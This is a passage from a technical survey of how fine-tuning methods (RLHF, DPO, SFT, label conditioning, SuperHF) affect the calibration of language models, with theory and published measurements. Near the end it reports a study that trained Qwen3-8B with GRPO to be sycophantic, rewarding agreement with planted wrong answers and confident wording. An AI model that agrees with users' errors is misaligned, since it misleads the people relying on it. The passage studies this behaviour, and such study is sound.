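In the formula for the optimum, this cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, so all good answers end up equally likely.

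GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA by training Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the base model favoured. These runs collapsed further than the formula requires, since equal rewards should have preserved the original ratio. This fits the finding by Sinha and colleagues that training reinforces common answers faster than rare ones. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers about equally often. On open-ended chat prompts, MARA scored 1.45 and GRPO 1.32 on a reward model not used in training.

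MARA restores variety, which is not the same as calibration. If both A and B pass the threshold, the model gives each 50%, whatever probabilities it gave them before fine-tuning. If only A passes, MARA changes nothing, and A still gets 92% with $\beta=0.1$.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, blame the loss of variety on the usual direction of the KL penalty, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. GX-Chen and colleagues find that the optimum for the opposite direction can also be concentrated. In the A/B example, reversing the penalty lowers A's share from 92% to 85% with $\beta=0.1$, and from almost 100% to 98% with $\beta=0.01$. Experimental results are mixed on which direction works better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results in mathematics with the usual direction, probably because the reverse kept the outputs more varied than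 was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports the opposite, but its penalty compares the model with an adjusted copy of its current self, not the starting model.

Training may also be unable to reach a good target. With a right-or-wrong reward, the ideal result is the starting model restricted to right answers, which keeps all the variety among them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small $\beta$ leads to collapse when the network cannot represent that distribution. Suppose training can reach only two models, each scored by its accuracy minus $\beta$ times its divergence from the starting model. One gives varied answers, is right 98% of the time and has a divergence of 0.1 nats. The other always gives the same right answer and has a divergence of 5 nats. With $\beta=0.1$, the varied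 model scores 0.97 and the repetitive one 0.50. With $\beta=0.001$, the varied model scores 0.980 and the repetitive one 0.995.

### Labels in the training text

Developers can also condition a model using predictive loss alone, by labelling the training text. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) did this for games and simulated robots. The researchers took records of past play and inserted before each move the total reward the player earned from then on. A transformer learned to predict the next move from the earlier moves, the situations and these totals. To get good play, an operator enters a high total, and the model predicts the moves of a player who would earn it. porby compares the total to a skill level in chess, since the same model can play well or badly depending on the number it gets.

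Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, applied the idea to language. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of the training text, and the researchers put a special "good" or "bad" token in front of each one. The model learned to predict the labelled text with ordinary predictive loss. To use the model, the operator supplies the "good" token. This method lets the model learn from the bad text, which it couldn't do if the developer deleted that text.

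The researchers pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens for three purposes: to avoid offensive language, to avoid leaking personal data, and to follow a Python style guide. The generated text had an average toxicity score of 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after pretraining with labels. Prompts written to provoke bad outputs still became more effective with each round of attack, but the models trained with labels did up to ten times better than ordinary ones on toxicity and personal data.

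Using the labels from the start also worked better than adding them later. For personal data, the score was 0.0013 when the whole of pretraining used labels, 0.0018 when only the second half did, and 0.0023 when only the last tenth did. The labelled models were slightly less varied than ordinary ones but did not collapse. They were slightly better than ordinary models at predicting the last word of a passage, but worse at writing working code.

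Korbak and colleagues did not measure calibration, but we can work out what to expect from the A/B example. If the training text answers A 60% of the time and B 40%, regardless of which is right, and a "good" token marks the right answers, the model will learn to give A 69% after that token. This is a calibrated prediction of the labelled text, but it again overstates the 60% chance that A is true. The distortion is limited because predictive loss stops changing the model once it matches the labelled data. To recover the 60%, developers could put the label after the answer and read off the probability the model gives to "good".

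### Separate tokens for separate properties

In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby suspects that RLHF harms calibration partly because it combines many wishes into a single reward. For example, a model conditioned on niceness and correctness scores that add up to 1.0 could give an answer that scores 0.9 for niceness and 0.1 for correctness, or the reverse. Calibration is a subtle property that the reward presumably doesn't measure, so training can worsen it without lowering the reward. He acknowledges that real feedback isn't a simple sum of scores, and that GPT-4's miscalibration may have been a correct result of conditioning on what the raters preferred.

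He proposes giving each property its own token with its own strength. A request for high niceness and very low correctness should then produce a cheerful falsehood, such as his example that dolphins have thumbs hidden inside their flippers. To predict such text well, a model has to represent the two properties separately. If developers found that a token for an authoritative tone harmed calibration, they could add a token for calibration and let the model learn the difference. Programs could label arithmetic and proofs, and other AI systems could label the rest. He expects a slightly wrong label to do less damage than a slightly wrong reward, because nothing in the system searches for ways to maximise the label.

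Calibration is harder to label than niceness because it can't be judged from a single answer. Suppose developers label each answer with its Brier score. If A is correct, an author who gave it 60% gets a penalty of 0.16, while one who claimed certainty gets none. The best-labelled answers are therefore those whose authors claimed certainty and were lucky, and a model conditioned on that label will claim certainty too. A system that minimised its expected Brier score would say 60% if A had a 60% chance of being correct. Decision transformers have the same weakness in games of chance, where a high total reward may reflect luck. Developers could avoid the problem here by labelling each answer with its author's calibration over many answers.

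### Predictive loss on the model's own answers

*SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) kept the reward model of RLHF but replaced the reinforcement learning. In each round, the language model generates typically 16 answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the best one. The language model then trains on that answer with predictive loss, plus a KL penalty that keeps it close to the starting model.

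They tested calibration on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, using the probabilities the models gave to the four answer letters. The figures below are the average squared gap between probability and accuracy, so lower figures mean better calibration.

| Starting model | Before | After RLHF | After SuperHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (base) | 0.0212 | 0.0162 | 0.0158 |
| LLaMA-7B after SFT | 0.0081 | 0.0102 | 0.0050 |

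When training started from the SFT model, RLHF raised the typical calibration gap from about 9 percentage points to about 10, while SuperHF lowered it to about 7. When training started from the base model, both methods improved calibration by nearly the same amount.

Mukobi and colleagues speculate that predictive loss explains the improvement. This can be only part of the explanation, because the loss trains the model to predict the selected answers, and selection changes how often each answer appears. If developers keep only right answers to the A/B question and retrain the model on them, A rises from 60% to 69%. A second round brings it to 77% and a third to 84%. Each round is ordinary predictive training, but repeated rounds push the model towards certainty. The SuperHF experiments showed a related effect. Without the KL penalty, the model earned the highest rewards but gave very similar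 answers to different prompts. With a strong penalty, the variety of its answers hardly changed, and it earned slightly less reward.

### Rewards built from a target distribution

Developers can keep reinforcement learning and build the desired distribution into the reward. *MaD-RL* (2026) derives such rewards for calibrating language models. If $P^*$ is the target distribution, the rewards for the two directions of the KL divergence are

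$$R_{\text{forward}}(y)=\frac{P^*(y)}{\pi(y)}-1,\qquad R_{\text{reverse}}(y)=\log P^*(y)-\log\pi(y).$$

Suppose the target is 60% for A and 40% for B, and the model gives A 90%. The forward reward is then −0.33 for A and 3 for B, and the reverse reward is −0.41 for A and 1.39 for B. Both rewards shift probability from A to B, and both are zero once the model gives A 60%.

Developers seldom know the target, however. For most questions they have only an answer key, so the natural target puts nearly all the probability on the listed answer. Suppose a model cannot tell many questions apart, and the key lists A for 60% of them. With the forward reward, the optimum is the average of the targets, which gives A very nearly 60%. With the reverse reward, the optimum is their normalised geometric average, which gives A 71% if each target puts 99% on the listed answer, and 80% if each puts 99.9% on it.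 The direction of the divergence therefore matters a good deal for calibration when training compares the model with an answer key.

When the target puts all its probability on the right answer, the forward reward is the usual reward of 1 or 0 divided by the model's probability for that answer, minus a constant. Sinha and colleagues proposed the same scaling to preserve variety. They add that, under this scaling, a KL penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse and only sets a compromise between the target and the starting model. In the A/B example, the target and the starting model are both 60/40, so the model would stay calibrated for every value of $\beta$. The drawback is that updates can be noisy. A right answer to which the model gives a 1% chance earns a reward of 99 when it is sampled, and a single such answer can dominate an update.

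### Whether these methods match reinforcement learning

Developers mostly choose methods for capability, so a method that preserves calibration will have little influence if it produces weaker models. Chen and colleagues reported that their decision transformer matched or beat the best methods of its class on Atari games and other standard tasks. *Decision Titan* (2026) credits decision transformers with avoiding much of the instability of older methods. But those comparisons only covered learning from fixed records, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names "stitching" as the central limitation. Suppose one recorded player earns 5 points in the first half of a game and none in the second, and another earns none in the first half and 5 in the second. The best strategy combines the two good halves for 10 points, but no record has a total of 10, so the model has never seen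 how a game with that total begins.

In language, the evidence varies with the task. Korbak and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out of their comparison because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning. Their models were tiny, and the task was to avoid certain kinds of text, which is easier than solving new problems. Google added control tokens to a fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, a much larger model from 2023, with good results on toxicity. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), suggests that labelling reduces capability because ordinary text without the tokens then differs from the model's training data. Labelling only part of the data might reduce that loss.

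SuperHF earned higher scores from a separate reward model than RLHF did, and when GPT-4 compared the answers of eight models, the SuperHF model that started from SFT ranked first. SuperHF was also easier to tune. Across 100 training runs with different settings, reward rose in 85% of the SuperHF runs and 15% of the RLHF runs. But SuperHF took about six times as long to train. All the models had about 7 billion parameters.

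Mathematics and science questions are a harder test because developers want the model to find solutions that it rarely produces at first. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a method that comes close to literal conditioning. A copy of the model has a correct solution in its prompt, and the model learns to match the copy's probabilities for each token without having the solution in its own prompt. On science questions and a path-finding puzzle, this method equalled or beat GRPO in average accuracy.

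Conditioning on good examples did worse when the model had many attempts at each question, because further attempts rarely solved anything new. It failed completely on a version of the puzzle that required unusual routes. Nicolicioiu and colleagues attribute this to the method's optimum, which multiplies each answer's original probability by how much seeing a correct solution raises it. The solutions shown are usually common ones, and they raise the probability of similar answers most. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would preserve the relative probabilities of equally correct answers. Conditioning on good examples can therefore match reinforcement learning on average but still narrow the model more.

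For short factual answers, developers lose little by keeping a calibrated model, since they can always take its most probable answer. Training on whole solutions helps more with long proofs, because taking the most probable next step each time may not lead to a correct proof. Developers therefore have the least reason to give up reinforcement learning in mathematics and code, where they now use RLVR.

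## Why next-token training produces calibrated answers, and when it does not

Developers who consider giving up reinforcement learning for the sake of calibration need to know how much calibration next-token training provides. The training loss scores predictions of individual tokens, and calibration on tokens does not obviously imply calibration on answers, which is what readers care about. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple found that base models are often well calibrated about the meaning of their answers too. They explain this with a theorem and two conjectures.

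### Grouping answers by meaning

To measure semantic confidence, researchers need a rule for which answers mean the same. Nakkiran and colleagues use a collapsing function $B$, which takes a question $x$ and a written answer $z$ and puts the answer into one of $K$ classes. All the wordings of "Paris" go into one class, those of "Rome" into another. The model's probability for a class is the total over all the strings in it:

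$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k}p(z\mid x).$$

Let $k^*$ be the class with the highest probability and $c=\pi_x(k^*)$ the semantic confidence. With $y$ as the correct answer, the model is semantically calibrated if

$$\Pr\big(B_x(y)=k^*\mid c\big)=c\quad\text{for every value of } c.$$

In the experiments, a program extracted the final answer when the model wrote only a number or ended its reasoning with one. When the model wrote a full sentence, a second language model reduced it to a short standard form. For factual questions, the second model also judged which short forms were equivalent, so "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" counted as one answer. The theory allows any grouping of answers, including by the language they are written in.

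### Calibration as the absence of an easy improvement

Suppose that on some set of questions a model has a semantic confidence of 70%, but its favourite answer is right only 60% of the time. A simple rule would lower its loss. Whenever its confidence is 70%, it multiplies the probability of every wording of its favourite answer by $e^w$, with $w$ negative, and rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. If $a$ is the accuracy, the expected loss on these questions changes by

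$$\Delta L(w)=\log\big(1-c+c\,e^{w}\big)-a\,w.$$

At $w=0$ the slope of this function is $c-a=0.1$, so a slightly negative $w$ reduces the loss. The best value is $w\approx-0.44$, which lowers confidence to 60% and the loss by 0.023 nats per question. If confidence had equalled accuracy, the slope at $w=0$ would have been zero, and because the function is convex, no other $w$ would have reduced the loss.

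The theorem extends this to all levels of confidence at once. Let $\tau$ be any rule that assigns each confidence level an adjustment between −1 and 1, and let $p^\tau$ be the model after remapping:

$$p^\tau(z\mid x)\;\propto\;\begin{cases}p(z\mid x)\,e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if } B_x(z)=k^*,\\ p(z\mid x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the model is semantically calibrated exactly when

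$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p^\tau(y\mid x)\big]\quad\text{for every } \tau.$$

A model is calibrated if and only if no remapping of its confidence would lower its loss. This condition is called local loss optimality. It is local because the comparison is only with remapped versions of the same model, so a model that has learned very little can still satisfy it.

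They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated if and only if remapping could reduce its loss by very little. At a single confidence level, a gap of $\varepsilon$ between confidence and accuracy means that remapping would reduce the loss by at least $2\varepsilon^2$ nats per question. If no remapping could reduce the loss by more than 0.001 nats, the average gap is therefore at most about two percentage points. The idea comes from *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (2023), which Nakkiran co-wrote. It showed that, for yes-or-no predictions, the amount by which gradual adjustments could reduce the loss bounds the calibration error from above and below.

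### What pretraining would have to find

The theorem holds for every model, every grouping and every set of questions, but it doesn't imply that pretraining produces a model that passes the test. Nakkiran and colleagues get there by assuming that a pretrained model has already learned any easily learned change that would lower its loss. They consider this plausible because it is a much weaker assumption than that the model is the best possible.

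The assumption has some theoretical support. A 2024 theorem by Błasiok and colleagues says roughly that if a small network can represent a set of improvements, then minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks captures almost all of them. *$L_2$-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) gives a related guarantee for training with a penalty on large parameters. However, both results apply when the minimum is reached, and the training of a large language model may not reach it.

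The theorem concerns loss on new data, so it does not rule out overconfident image classifiers, such as the 110-layer network that Guo and colleagues studied, even though developers train them with log loss too. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that developers of language models watch the loss on text outside the training set and stop before it rises, whereas developers of classifiers care about the error rate and often continue training after the loss on new data has begun to rise.

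The other conjecture concerns what counts as easy to learn. The remapping changes the probabilities of whole answers, but a language model writes one token at a time. To carry out the remapping, it has to multiply the probability of each possible next token by

$$1+\big(e^{\tau(c)}-1\big)\,g$$

and rescale, where $g$ is the probability that the answer will end up in the favourite class if that token comes next. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Paris", "It's" or "Rome", and after "It's" it continues with "Paris" 70% of the time and "Rome" otherwise. Its confidence in Paris is $0.35+0.5\times0.7=70\%$. The correction to 60% looks like this:

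| First token | Probability before | $g$ | Factor | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 35% | 1 | 0.64 | 30% |
| It's | 50% | 0.7 | 0.75 | 50% |
| Rome | 15% | 0 | 1 | 20% |

After "It's", the probability of "Paris" also falls from 70% to 60%, so the total probability of "Paris" is $0.3+0.5\times0.6=60\%$. The probability of "It's" stays at 50% because the word gives no information about which city will follow.

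To make this correction, the network needs access to its overall confidence $c$ before it generates the first token, since $c$ determines which adjustment applies. It also needs $g$ at every later step. The correction depends on which answers the network is likely to give, not on which answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a network with access to $c$ and $g$ could make the correction with a small additional circuit, but they do not prove that training would find that circuit.

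The experiments use a simpler rule of thumb: a base model will be calibrated on a type of question if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. Checking this condition doesn't require an answer key, even though calibration itself depends on which answers are right.

### Base models that answer directly

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used four datasets:

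- GSM8K, which contains word problems from primary-school mathematics.
- OpenMathInstruct-2, with problems mostly at the level of mathematics competitions.
- TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions.
- SimpleQA, whose short factual questions were chosen to be hard for OpenAI's earlier models.

Each prompt contained five example questions with answers in the desired style: a word or short phrase, a complete sentence or, for mathematics only, written reasoning followed by an answer. The researchers took up to 10,000 questions from each dataset and sampled 50 answers to each from the model's unaltered probabilities. They measured calibration error with SmoothECE, a version of ECE that averages smoothly over neighbouring confidence levels instead of sorting answers into bins.

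Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. On the competition problems, for example, the Qwen3 base models with 4 to 14 billion parameters had calibration errors of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. As the theory predicts, calibration remained good whether the models answered in single words or full sentences. Full sentences spread a model's probability over many more wordings, and the sentences in the examples were deliberately varied.

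Larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones. Developers often keep the details of training secret, so the researchers used accuracy as a stand-in for scale. Among base models that answered directly, they found no correlation between accuracy and calibration error, and even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Earlier studies of multiple-choice tests, however, had found that token calibration improves with scale.

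Calibration did not get worse as models became more accurate, which is mildly encouraging for the hope that a capable model can remain a predictor. But good calibration is weak evidence that a model resembles porby's ideal predictor, because a model with half a billion parameters can be well calibrated even though it is far from the correct distribution in most contexts.

### After fine-tuning

Many of the fine-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually towards overconfidence. The theory gives no reason to expect RLHF, DPO or RLVR to produce calibrated models. A remapping that would lower predictive loss is an improvement only for a training method that minimises that loss, and these methods optimise something else. The theory doesn't rule out that a model trained this way will happen to be calibrated.

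An overconfident model's maximum possible calibration error shrinks as its accuracy rises. A model that gives the same answer in all 50 samples for each question and is right 90% of the time has a calibration error of 0.1, and no overconfident model with that accuracy can have a larger one. Apart from this limit, Nakkiran and colleagues saw little connection between accuracy and calibration in overconfident models. A new fine-tuned model may therefore have a lower calibration error only because it is more accurate.

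The clearest evidence on how each training stage affects calibration comes from comparing the base Mistral-7B model with a version after SFT and a version after SFT and then DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. We would expect this if the training objective matters more than fine-tuning itself. DPO's log loss measures how well a model predicts people's preferences, which it can do without being calibrated about the facts.

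The Mistral comparison covers only one family of models, and it does not fully support a later change of wording. In the abstract of November 2025, Nakkiran and colleagues wrote that reinforcement-learning forms of instruction-tuning break calibration. In the version for the ICLR 2026 conference, they blame "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The broader phrase covers DPO, which is not strictly reinforcement learning. Taken literally, it also covers SFT, but the Mistral results do not support the claim that SFT breaks calibration.

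### Reasoning before answering

Base models lost their calibration and became underconfident on both mathematics datasets when they wrote out their reasoning first (chain-of-thought). If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it reaches the right answer in about 60% of its samples. If the failed attempts end in many different wrong answers, the right answer is easily the most common, so the semantic confidence is 60% while the accuracy is close to 100%. Nakkiran and colleagues observed this pattern on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but had only a weak lead.

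The same base models were calibrated when they answered such problems immediately, so the mathematics does not explain the poor calibration. The conjecture about self-knowledge could explain it. To raise its confidence from 60% towards 100%, the model would have to favour, from the first token, the lines of reasoning that lead to its most common answer. But it usually doesn't know what that answer will be until it has finished reasoning, because reasoning helps by letting the model find answers it could not have given immediately.

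Fine-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the competition problems. These results are compatible with the inflated token probabilities that Damani and colleagues found after reasoning, because each chain of reasoning commits the model to one answer, and that answer can differ between chains.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the explanation with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) probe, which adds a small number of trainable parameters to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. They trained the added parameters to output, without any reasoning, whatever final answer the model tended to give to a GSM8K problem, right or wrong. The KL divergence between the model's real distribution of answers and the probe's prediction measures how hard it is for the model to predict its own answers in advance.

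They did this for five Qwen2.5 base models in all three styles, giving 15 cases. Calibration error was small when the divergence was small. Both were large in the chain-of-thought cases and when the smallest model answered in full sentences. That last case is the most informative, because the chain-of-thought results could reflect some other effect of reasoning. The probe supports the explanation but hardly settles it, because it covered only one dataset and one family of models.

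The base models in the chain-of-thought experiments had only predictive training, yet their answers contained a large systematic error that anyone could detect by sampling 50 times. Predictive loss penalises such an error, but training removes it only if the model can learn the correction.

### Familiar questions and correctable errors

Strictly, the argument applies only when the questions come from the same distribution as the training text. Nobody pretrains a model on trivia questions alone, so Nakkiran and colleagues assume that a large and varied body of text makes the model behave as if it had trained on each dataset. They expect this to fail for TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. If most people who write about a subject make the same mistake, a model that predicts their writing well will repeat it with high confidence.

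Semantic calibration also covers only the model's most probable answer. A stronger standard would require the probabilities of all possible answers to be jointly calibrated. When there are many possible answers, even measuring this would take an unrealistic amount of data, and the researchers don't expect pretraining to meet the standard.

Even for the favourite answer, errors can cancel out. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of its answers to a set of questions, half about geography and half about sport, and gets 90% of the geography questions right but only 50% of the sport questions. It is perfectly calibrated on the whole set, but underconfident on geography and overconfident on sport. Correcting the two errors separately would reduce the predictive loss by about 0.10 nats per question, over four times as much as the correction from 70% to 60%. The model can easily tell geography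 from sport, so pretraining should remove both errors. Nakkiran and colleagues use this reasoning to explain how one model can be calibrated on several datasets at once. If the model couldn't easily recognise the difference between the two halves, the errors would probably remain.

The ideal predictor in porby's argument has no systematic errors in any context. The argument for semantic calibration is much narrower and covers only familiar data and errors that the model could easily learn to correct. It would not cover a bias towards some goal that appeared only on unusual inputs, or only in a pattern the network couldn't easily detect in itself.

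### Why a calibrated model invents facts

Developers do not always want calibration. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that a calibrated model has to state falsehoods about certain kinds of facts, even if its training text contains no errors. This theorem is the precursor to the result about birthdays by Kalai and colleagues.

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" gives the example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Such facts, like the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern. A model that suggests words as people type should treat sentences of this kind as likely, because people write many of them. But if the model composes one itself, the sentence will almost certainly be false.

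The theorem concerns a model that generates text without a prompt. Let $p$ be the distribution of facts in real text and $g$ the distribution of statements the model generates. Here, the model is calibrated if the statements that have a given probability under $g$ have that same probability under $p$, on average. Semantic calibration instead compares a model's confidence with its accuracy on a set of questions.

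As in the birthday result, the rate of falsehoods depends on the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Statisticians call the link between this share and the chance of meeting a new fact the Good–Turing estimate. Let $\widehat{MF}$ be that share for the facts in $n$ training documents. With 99% probability over training sets, the rate of false statements satisfies

$$g(H)\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\text{miscalibration}-300\,\frac{|F|}{|H|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt n},$$

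where $F$ is the set of true statements and $H$ the set of plausible false ones. Suppose a million posts each report one lunch, half of them report a lunch mentioned nowhere else, and there are a million possible false reports for every true one. The last two terms are then 0.0003 and 0.007. If the model is perfectly calibrated, at least 49% of the lunches it reports must be false.

The bound holds because about half of the lunches in new posts will be ones the training text never mentioned, so about half of a calibrated model's reports must also describe unmentioned lunches. The model cannot distinguish the ones that happened from the ones that did not, and nearly all the possibilities are false. A model that only repeated lunches from its training text would produce no false reports, but it would assign no probability to about half of what people write. Its miscalibration would be about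 0.5, which reduces the bound to about zero.

Kalai and Vempala also show that one cannot prove a much higher rate in general. They describe an artificial model that reports a random lunch from the training text half the time and a random lunch the text doesn't mention the other half. This model is almost perfectly calibrated, and at most half of its reports are false.

The theorem does not show that all invented facts are inevitable. A model can be calibrated without making arithmetic errors or inventing references, because arithmetic follows rules that it can learn and most books and articles are mentioned many times in its training data. Kalai and Vempala suspect that invented references have other causes, such as a network too small to store every title.

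The proof also assumes that every unmentioned fact is equally likely to be true. If people ate the same lunch every day, for example, a model could learn their habits and invent less. *Innovation* (2026) restates the theorem and adds complementary lower bounds. It points out that under a weaker form of the equal-likelihood assumption, the original bound depends on the size of the training text and becomes vacuous once that text is large enough.

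Developers who want fewer false statements therefore have a reason to give up this kind of calibration. Kalai and Vempala suggest this happens after pretraining, and they reprint OpenAI's calibration graphs for GPT-4 in support. They acknowledge that those graphs show calibration on a multiple-choice test, which is a different quantity. A model could stop making up what people ate for lunch and still give accurate probabilities for multiple-choice options, so the theorem doesn't explain why GPT-4's probabilities became less accurate. Miscalibration doesn't guarantee honesty either, since a model can also depart from the distribution of real text by inventing more.

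Learning to say "I don't know" can also make a model look worse on semantic calibration. Suppose a fine-tuned model declines to answer in 40 of its 50 samples. Under the procedure Nakkiran and colleagues describe, the refusals would form the largest group and would not match the correct answer, so the model would appear 80% confident and wrong. Some of the overconfidence measured in fine-tuned models on questions as hard as those in SimpleQA could be abstention.

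## What each fine-tuning method does to measured calibration

Published measurements show effects of fine-tuning on calibration that range from severe damage to clear improvement. Researchers have tested different training methods on different models and have not always measured the same thing. Much of the argument goes back to a pair of graphs OpenAI published in 2023.

### GPT-4 before and after fine-tuning

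OpenAI tested GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and took the probabilities of the answer letters as the model's confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after fine-tuning, which included reinforcement learning with PPO.

These graphs show calibration only at the start and end of OpenAI's fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of the damage came from SFT and how much from reinforcement learning. People often cite them as proof that RLHF ruins calibration, which is a stronger claim than they support. The probabilities also remain quite usable at an ECE of 0.074. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time.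 For the earlier GPT-3.5, answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

Later OpenAI models often give their answers a probability of exactly 1.0. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini did so on 45.7% of MMLU questions and GPT-4o on 22.7%. Because all of these answers have the same probability, it can't be used to tell which of them are more likely to be correct.

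### Supervised fine-tuning

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that SFT generally made calibration worse, even though it keeps the predictive loss. The amount depended on the data and the length of training. Zhu, Xu and colleagues trained the base model LLaMA-7B on two collections of example answers, Alpaca and OpenAssistant, which they cut to the same size. An OpenAI model had produced Alpaca's 52,000 examples by expanding 175 hand-written tasks, while thousands of volunteers had written OpenAssistant. They then measured token confidence on ordinary English text, on names in Wikipedia articles and on MMLU.

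Fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration the most. After one pass over the OpenAssistant data, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose quickly in the second and third passes. Training with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, did less damage, and further passes often changed the ECE by only about 0.001.

Zhu and colleagues blame the damage on the similarity of the Alpaca examples, whose answers cluster tightly when mapped by meaning. However, Alpaca is also machine-written, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The damage grows with each pass through the data, which fits the older explanation that Guo and colleagues gave for overconfident image classifiers. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is A 60% of the time, and one such question appears in the training data with the answer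 A. A model trained on this question three times can reduce its training loss by memorising A, and some of the extra confidence will carry over to similar questions.

SFT appears less harmful in other measurements. In the SuperHF experiments, LLaMA-7B had a typical calibration gap on MMLU of about 9 percentage points after SFT, compared with about 15 for the base model. The Mistral model that Nakkiran and colleagues tested was better calibrated after SFT alone than after SFT and DPO. SFT can therefore improve or worsen calibration. A short run on varied examples may improve it, probably because the model learns what kind of answer a multiple-choice question requires.

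### Preference training and reinforcement learning

Zhu and colleagues also put their Alpaca-trained model through three passes of RLHF and were surprised to find no significant further rise in ECE. This was a weak test of whether RLHF harms calibration, because it used LoRA, which had limited the damage in SFT, and started from the model that SFT had harmed most. GPT-4 ranked the answers in place of human raters. The SuperHF experiments, which started from a better-calibrated SFT model, did find a small loss of calibration after RLHF.

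The evidence against DPO is more consistent but comes from few models. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found marked overconfidence in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained with DPO, which agrees with the Mistral result. Damani and colleagues used RLVR to train a model on right-or-wrong rewards, and its token probabilities had an ECE of 0.36 after training.

A reward can also encourage falsehood directly. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic, agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Each prompt contained a planted wrong answer. The model earned 1 point for agreeing with it, lost 1 for contradicting it and earned 0.2 for hedging, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for words that expressed certainty. As a control, Sahoo gave another copy a short round of SFT on correct trivia answers. The original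 model and both fine-tuned versions then answered 1,000 MMLU questions.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.097 | 55.6% |
| After SFT on correct answers | 0.099 | 53.9% |
| After sycophancy training | 0.103 | 54.9% |

Sycophancy training raised the ECE by 0.006, well within the noise. The paper reports p-values of 0.38 against the starting model and 0.41 against the SFT version (its abstract gives the 0.41 for the rise of 0.006). If training had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear in about two out of five tests. Sahoo uses "collapse" in the title for the state the trend points towards, and presents the result as only directional.

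The experiment could not have detected a true change as small as 0.006, because the 95% confidence interval for the starting model's ECE ran from 0.075 to 0.126. It would probably have detected a change as large as GPT-4's. The training was also short, at 750 steps, and a KL penalty kept the model near its starting point. Sahoo describes the starting model as raw pretrained weights but attributes the weak effect to its "instruction-tuned resistance". Before the training began, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts. If it had already been fine-tuned, the result is weak evidence of what sycophantic rewards would do to a base model. The certainty bonus rewarded confident wording, but Sahoo measured the probabilities of answer letters.

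### Finished chat models

Most studies of fine-tuned models test them in a chat format, with markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's, while base models get plain text. Some of the apparent damage from fine-tuning could therefore come from the format. To separate the two effects, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six base models and their fine-tuned versions on MMLU questions, using both the plain prompt and the chat format for the fine-tuned versions.

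| Model | Accuracy, base and chat | ECE, base | ECE, fine-tuned, plain prompt | ECE, fine-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63%, 69% | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74%, 79% | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68%, 73% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81%, 83% | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49%, 58% | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73%, 74% | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

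The ECE rose in every case, from an average of 0.06 to 0.19 with the same plain prompt and to 0.22 in the chat format, so fine-tuning itself accounts for about five-sixths of the increase. The Brier score also got worse for all six models, even though their accuracy improved.

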